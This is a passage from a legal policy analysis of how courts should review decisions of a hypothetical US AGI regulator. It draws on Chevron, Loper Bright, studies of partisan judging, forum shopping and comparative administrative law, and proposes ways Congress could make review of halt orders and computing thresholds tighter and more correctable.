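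*Enfield* applies to facts as well as the meaning of words, because the trial judge also decided a fact about emissions. If an Australian statute let an authority suspend any system that "poses" an unreasonable risk, a developer could argue that the risk must exist in fact and ask the judge to decide whether it does on new expert evidence. Australian drafters usually avoid this by writing "if the authority is satisfied that". The court then asks only whether the authority reached that view lawfully and reasonably.

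### How often do regulators lose?

A single loss rate for regulators across these countries would mean little, because each court counts different kinds of case and companies choose which ones to bring. Comparing outcomes by subject is more informative. Regulators protecting health under scientific uncertainty usually win, though judges still scrutinize their decisions. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 EU laws and rulings and found that judges were more consistent than lawmakers in requiring plausible evidence of a hazard.

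European courts overturn competition regulators' decisions fairly often. In 2002 the Court of First Instance annulled three of the European Commission's merger bans, including Tetra Laval's. The Commission responded by appointing a chief economist and having separate teams of officials challenge draft decisions. Courts have since annulled its fines of €1.06 billion against Intel, €997 million against Qualcomm and €1.49 billion against Google, though it has won other cases of similar size. Intel waited more than 12 years for its annulment. An AI regulator would resemble a competition regulator in some ways, since it would also make predictions about a few rich companies with excellent lawyers.

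In *Bank Mellat* the judges ruled against the regulator after asking why it had not restricted similar banks, and in *Tetra Laval* after asking whether evidence supported its forecast. Weighing harms against benefits mattered less, and in the bond cases it did not change the policy. Proportionality probably controls experts better than hard look review does on the question of milder measures, because an authority cannot cure an unnecessary halt by rewriting its reasons. But its last step, balancing harms against benefits, requires judges to weigh what they cannot measure. Congress could leave out that step and let the court decide for itself only whether a milder measure that the developer had formally offered would have been enough. The Commission would still judge how much risk is too much, subject to *State Farm*.

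## Does stronger review only move power from officials to judges?

If Congress let a court decide for itself whether a milder measure would have been enough, some of the authority's power would pass to unelected judges. But stronger review mostly lets judges stop an authority and gives them very little power to act in its place. Whether the public is better off depends on who controls the authority and how easily Congress can correct the judges' mistakes.

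### The democratic objection

Federal judges hold office for life, and most are generalists. If they overrule an authority's experts, voters who dislike the result cannot vote the judges out. Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar, called this the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). He argued that a court that strikes down a statute defeats the wishes of the people's elected representatives. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took the argument further in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He argued that citizens disagree in good faith about rights, and that a working democracy should settle those disagreements through representatives whom everyone has an equal say in choosing, rather than by a majority vote among judges.

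Bickel and Waldron wrote about courts that strike down statutes, and Waldron expressly set aside review of agencies. Their argument is weaker against most suits over an AGI authority's decisions, because a judge who holds an agency to its statute is enforcing a decision that elected representatives made. It applies fully to *Slaughter*, where six justices overrode Congress's choice to protect commissioners from dismissal.

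This concern also applies when a statute is vague, because the judge who picks its meaning is partly choosing a policy. Justice Kagan wrote in her *Loper Bright* dissent that the Court had replaced judicial humility with "judicial hubris" and had given itself "exclusive power over every open issue" in regulatory law. *Chevron* had rested partly on the fact that the president answers to voters and judges do not.

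The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright*, an October 2026 paper, explains how a judge could use the new framework to reach a preferred result. Agencies won only 4 of the 19 cases in which the court called the disputed term unambiguous, but 16 of the 18 in which it found that Congress gave the agency discretion. A judge who dislikes a rule can choose the first finding, and one who likes it can choose the second, because the boundary between them is loose enough to allow either in many cases.

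### Limits on a judge's power

Defenders of courts reply that judges work under constraints that officials lack. A court cannot choose its subject and must wait for someone with standing to sue. It normally publishes its reasons, and a higher court can reverse it. If a court misreads a statute, Congress can amend it.

These constraints are real, but they are weakest where an AI case would need them most. Judges give the fewest reasons when they are in a hurry, and in 2025 the Supreme Court granted many emergency requests from the government with little or no explanation. An appeal only moves the decision to other judges. Congress can reverse a ruling quickly, as it did in 2009, less than two years after a decision on deadlines for pay discrimination claims. But Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge studied laws that overrode Supreme Court readings of statutes between 1967 and 2011, and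 found that they became much rarer after 1998. A critic of *Loper Bright* interviewed by ProPublica thought Congress was unlikely to respond with more detailed legislation.

In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, Desai argues that the decision was a statement of principle, that courts have the final word on what the law means, rather than a power grab. Chief Justice Roberts did not criticise any particular agency reading that *Chevron* had protected, and he left Congress free to delegate discretion. Desai also expects practical constraints to limit the decision's effect, because agencies still know more than judges, many disputes mix law with facts, and courts and litigants have limited time. He worries that alarm about the decision could do more damage than the decision itself.

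Another reply is that *Chevron* had already moved power away from Congress and towards presidents. The Christian Science Monitor's *After momentous term, Supreme Court cements Federalist Society vision as law* recalled that Neil Gorsuch, as an appeals judge in 2016, wrote that the doctrine had swallowed "huge amounts of core judicial and legislative power". Senator Eric Schmitt argued in Notice & Comment that *Chevron* invited Congress to write vague laws and agencies to stretch them. A survey of 128 officials who draft federal rules, described in Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?*, gives some support to the point about agencies. Respondents indicated that their agencies read statutes more boldly when they expected *Chevron* deference.

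Presidents can also use *Loper Bright* to reopen rules of their choosing, though judges still decide whether the changes are lawful. In July 2026 two federal wildlife agencies stopped counting damage to habitat as "harm" to protected species, although the Supreme Court had upheld the old definition in 1995. According to *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026), they argued that agencies may abandon rules that do not match a statute's single best meaning. A lawyer for a conservation group that is suing replied that finding that meaning is the courts' job.

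### How much deference changes results

Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, the largest study of *Chevron* in the appeals courts, examined 1,558 agency readings of statutes in decisions from 2003 to 2013 and found that courts upheld 71 per cent. Agencies won 77.3 per cent of the time under *Chevron*, 56.0 per cent under *Skidmore* and 38.5 per cent when judges decided afresh, according to Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site.

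The gap of almost 39 points between agency win rates under *Chevron* and under fresh review probably overstates the effect of deference, because judges decided which standard applied and had a reason to choose *Chevron* when they already agreed with the agency. If the standard alone explained the gap, agencies would now be winning fewer than four cases in ten, but they won 57 per cent of the cases that the Center for Progressive Reform collected after *Loper Bright*. Estimates also vary with the sample. *Agency Interpretations, Bell Curves, and Skidmore ooomph under Loper Bright* (2025), a post on the tax law blog Federal Tax Procedure, reported a different conclusion based on two smaller sets of opinions.

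Still, the standard of review sometimes decides the case. *Loper Bright in Action* (Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, 2025) describes a Labor Department rule that a trial court upheld under *Chevron* and an appeals court then struck down under *Loper Bright*.

### Do judges vote by party?

Giving judges more power would raise few democratic worries if they simply applied the law. The best evidence on whether they do so in agency cases predates *Loper Bright*. *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018) used the same set of appeals, enlarged to 1,613 agency readings, and classified both panels and readings as liberal or conservative. The most conservative panels accepted liberal readings 18 per cent of the time without *Chevron* and 66 per cent with it. The most liberal panels accepted conservative readings 18 per cent of the time without *Chevron* and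 51 per cent with it. For liberal readings, the gap between the most liberal and most conservative panels was 63 percentage points without *Chevron* and 25 with it.

Barnett and colleagues concluded that ending *Chevron* could give partisanship a larger role in judges' decisions. The finding has the same weakness as the win rates, because the panels chose which standard of review to apply. It is still the strongest evidence for Kagan's side, since it suggests that deference restrained judges of both parties.

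The Center for Progressive Reform's October paper looked for this pattern in 83 decisions after *Loper Bright*. Its counts appear in a critical reply, Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026).

| Judge's appointing party | Party behind the agency's reading | Cases | Judge called the term unambiguous | Judge found discretion |
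|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Democratic | 39 | 12 (31%) | 7 (18%) |
| Republican | Republican | 14 | 3 (21%) | 3 (21%) |
| Democratic | Republican | 12 | 2 (17%) | 3 (25%) |
| Democratic | Democratic | 18 | 2 (11%) | 3 (17%) |

These figures do not show that judges chose the step that suited their party. Republican appointees did call terms unambiguous more often when they reviewed Democratic readings, but the gap would almost disappear if one more of the 14 cases in the second row had gone that way. Democratic appointees found discretion slightly more often for Republican readings than for Democratic ones. The Center says its data are too limited for firm conclusions. The Foundation adds that nearly 3,000 trial court decisions now cite *Loper Bright*, though many probably do not apply it in substance.

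Studies of all kinds of cases find a clear but moderate party effect. In *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026) used software to classify the outcomes of about 32,000 appeals from 2017 to 2025. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached a conservative result in about 46 per cent of cases, and panels of three Republican appointees did so in about 68 per cent. Each additional Republican appointee added roughly seven percentage points. President Trump's appointees dissented more often than other Republican appointees but did not change the results. Most of these appeals did not involve regulators, so they are only a rough guide to how a panel might treat a regulator.

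The gaps are wider in politically charged cases. Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, studied challenges to the Trump administration's immigration policies in 2025. In the lower courts, Trump's appointees voted for the government 58 per cent of the time, other Republican appointees 29 per cent and Democratic appointees 21 per cent. Trump's appointees aged 55 or younger did so 80 per cent of the time, and his older appointees 33 per cent. Klerman suspects that the younger ones hope for promotion. The age comparison rests on only 19 votes, and he cites a study of religious freedom cases that found no difference by age. But if he is right, the judges most likely to favour a president would be the ones reviewing an authority the president controls.

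Regulatory cases also suggest that outcomes depend partly on which party's presidents appointed the judges. The National Labor Relations Board won nearly 75 per cent of 187 contested appeals from March 2021 on, but its success in each region tracked the mix of Democratic and Republican appointees there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests*. The split was starker in a survey of 21 rulings on Biden-era policies under the major questions doctrine, reported in Environmental Law Institute's *At End of Term, Court Pummels Agencies in Four Landmark Cases*. Democratic appointees upheld the policy in eight of the rulings, and Republican appointees struck it down in nine.

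Not everyone accepts that politics drives these results. Judge Harry Edwards of the D.C. Circuit, whom Fischman and Law quote, denied that ideology broadly influences decisions. Adelman and Glicksman (2020) concluded that most studies of the lower courts find only a modest effect, which also depends on which party holds the White House. Together, the studies suggest that a judge's party matters most when the legal test is loose and the issue is prominent. A dispute over halting a major AI project would be prominent, so Congress should try to make the test tight. It could name the authority's powers and expressly let it define key terms, which might restrain judges much as *Chevron* seems to have done.

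### Choosing a court

Party effects matter more if a company can pick its judges. Under *Chevron*, agencies won 83 per cent of cases in the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, but 66 per cent in the Ninth, according to Jotwell. The Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts* suggested that lawyers with a plausible challenge might prefer the appeals court in Cincinnati to the one in Washington, because the Cincinnati court applied *Chevron* less often.

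Opponents of the 2021 workplace vaccine rule sued in several regions, and the Fifth Circuit, based in New Orleans, blocked the rule. A lottery then sent all the challenges to the Sixth Circuit in Cincinnati, where a panel voted two to one to let the rule go ahead before the Supreme Court blocked it again.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation replies that trial courts assign cases at random and that the Center never asked plaintiffs why they sued where they did. It also argues that businesses may have had more to challenge in Democratic rules. That is a fair criticism of the Center's data. But random assignment offers little protection in a courthouse with one judge. In 2024 the body that sets policy for the federal courts advised them to assign suits seeking nationwide relief among all the judges in a district, but the Northern District of Texas declined to change its practice. An AI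 statute could avoid the problem by sending challenges to one appeals court, with a random panel for each case.

### Blocking power and acting power

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that courts have neither force nor will, only judgment. A judge can cancel a halt ordered by the hypothetical Frontier AI Commission but cannot inspect a data centre, test a model or decide which company to look at next. On this view, stronger review takes power from officials without giving it to anyone else.

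The distinction is important but easy to overstate. Under a licensing law, a judge who cancels a licence stops the company's project, and courts that struck down every computing threshold would in effect set a policy of having none. Officials also anticipate judicial review, and the survey of rule-drafters suggests that less deference makes them more cautious.

Review works best against an authority that does too much. Challengers won 59 per cent of 245 trial court orders on the second Trump administration's policies, according to a watchdog group's count reported in The Daily Beast's *New Study Shows Shocking Extent of Trump Appointees' Loyalty*. In the tariff case and Anthropic's California case, courts stopped officials from using powers that Congress had not given them.

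A court can do much less about an authority that does too little. If Congress has passed no AI statute, a judge has nothing to enforce. If the industry has captured the authority, its officials will issue few orders that anyone can challenge, and courts seldom review a refusal to enforce. Suppose a captured Commission wrongly lets 20 dangerous projects continue and wrongly halts one small rival of its favoured companies. Judges would probably review the halt but never see the other 20 cases, so even strict review would correct only one of the 21 mistakes.

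The main exception is a decision to weaken existing protection, because an agency must give reasons for repealing a rule. The Supreme Court overturned such a repeal in *State Farm*. Congress could use this requirement by setting an initial threshold in the statute and letting the authority change it only by rule. A captured authority that loosened the threshold would then have to defend the change in court if someone with standing sued.

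### Who gains under four arrangements

Two choices decide most of the distribution of power: whether the president can dismiss the authority's heads, and how strictly courts review its decisions.

| | Light review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| President cannot dismiss the heads | The authority's experts gain most, as at the Federal Reserve when it sets interest rates | Judges gain, and so do parties that can afford to sue, as in the challenge to the Fed's cap on debit card fees |
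| President can dismiss the heads | The president gains most, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models | Judges gain, and so do companies the president dislikes, as in Anthropic's California case |

The Fed's fee cap case shows that an agency's independence from the president does not guarantee deference from courts. The truck stop in *Corner Post* argued that the 21-cent cap was higher than Congress allowed. By late October 2026 the Eighth Circuit had refused the Fed's request for deference and invalidated the regulation, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. The winner wanted a lower cap, so strict review does not always favour deregulation.

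The cases that reach court tend to favour deregulation, because corporations challenge new regulation more often than they challenge repeals. NOTUS's *Why Donald Trump's Judicial Picks Will Be the Most Powerful Judges* reported that experts expected *Loper Bright* to hurt Democratic presidents more for this reason. A developer facing a $5 billion loss will find the money for a lawsuit, but the people a lax authority endangers may not know they have a reason to sue.

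If the authority's heads are insulated from political control, moving from light to strict review shifts power from one unelected group to another. The choice between officials and judges is then mainly about competence and honesty. The officials know more than judges, but under light review no one outside the authority would correct them if they were captured or careless. Light review of an insulated authority is therefore the riskiest choice when its predictions are hard to check.

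If the president controls the authority, as the president does nearly every American regulator after *Slaughter*, strict review takes power from someone voters can remove. The democratic objection to strict review is then much stronger than if the choice were only between unelected officials and unelected judges. But a presidential election is a poor check on a single order. Few voters would change their vote because a commission halted one company's training run but not another's, and a second-term president cannot run again.

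Judges should review some questions more strictly than others. They should defer to a president's appointees on how much risk the country should accept, because voters can judge that policy as a whole. They should closely examine whether the authority treated similar companies alike, considered milder measures and stayed within the powers Congress named. These questions require less technical knowledge, and a president's personal interest is most likely to distort the answers to them.

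### Making judges answerable

Congress cannot make judges stand for election, but it can reduce the harm from their mistakes. The simplest way is to limit how much of a halt order a court may cancel, so that one flaw, such as a failure to explain why using isolated machines would not be enough, does not invalidate the rest.

When a court sends an order back without cancelling it, the statute could give the Commission 14 days to repair its reasoning, after which the halt would lapse. Those 14 days would cost the developer in the running example about $380 million, so a judge should leave the order in place only when the Commission can probably fix the error. For rules, Congress could have the earlier threshold take effect again if a court cancels its replacement, so that some threshold always applies.

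Lawmakers need more help to override court rulings. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 created a fast procedure for cancelling an agency's rule, but Congress has no equivalent for reversing a court's reading of a statute. An AI statute could require the authority to report each such ruling to Congress and guarantee a floor vote within 60 days on a bill to restore the authority's reading. Either chamber could later change its procedures, and the president could veto the bill, but a vote would at least force members to take a public position.

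No procedure of this kind would help against a constitutional ruling such as *Slaughter*, which only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can reverse. In Britain, by contrast, judges can declare that an Act of Parliament violates human rights, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. In 2004 the House of Lords made such a declaration about detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The next year Parliament replaced that detention with the control orders that AF later challenged.
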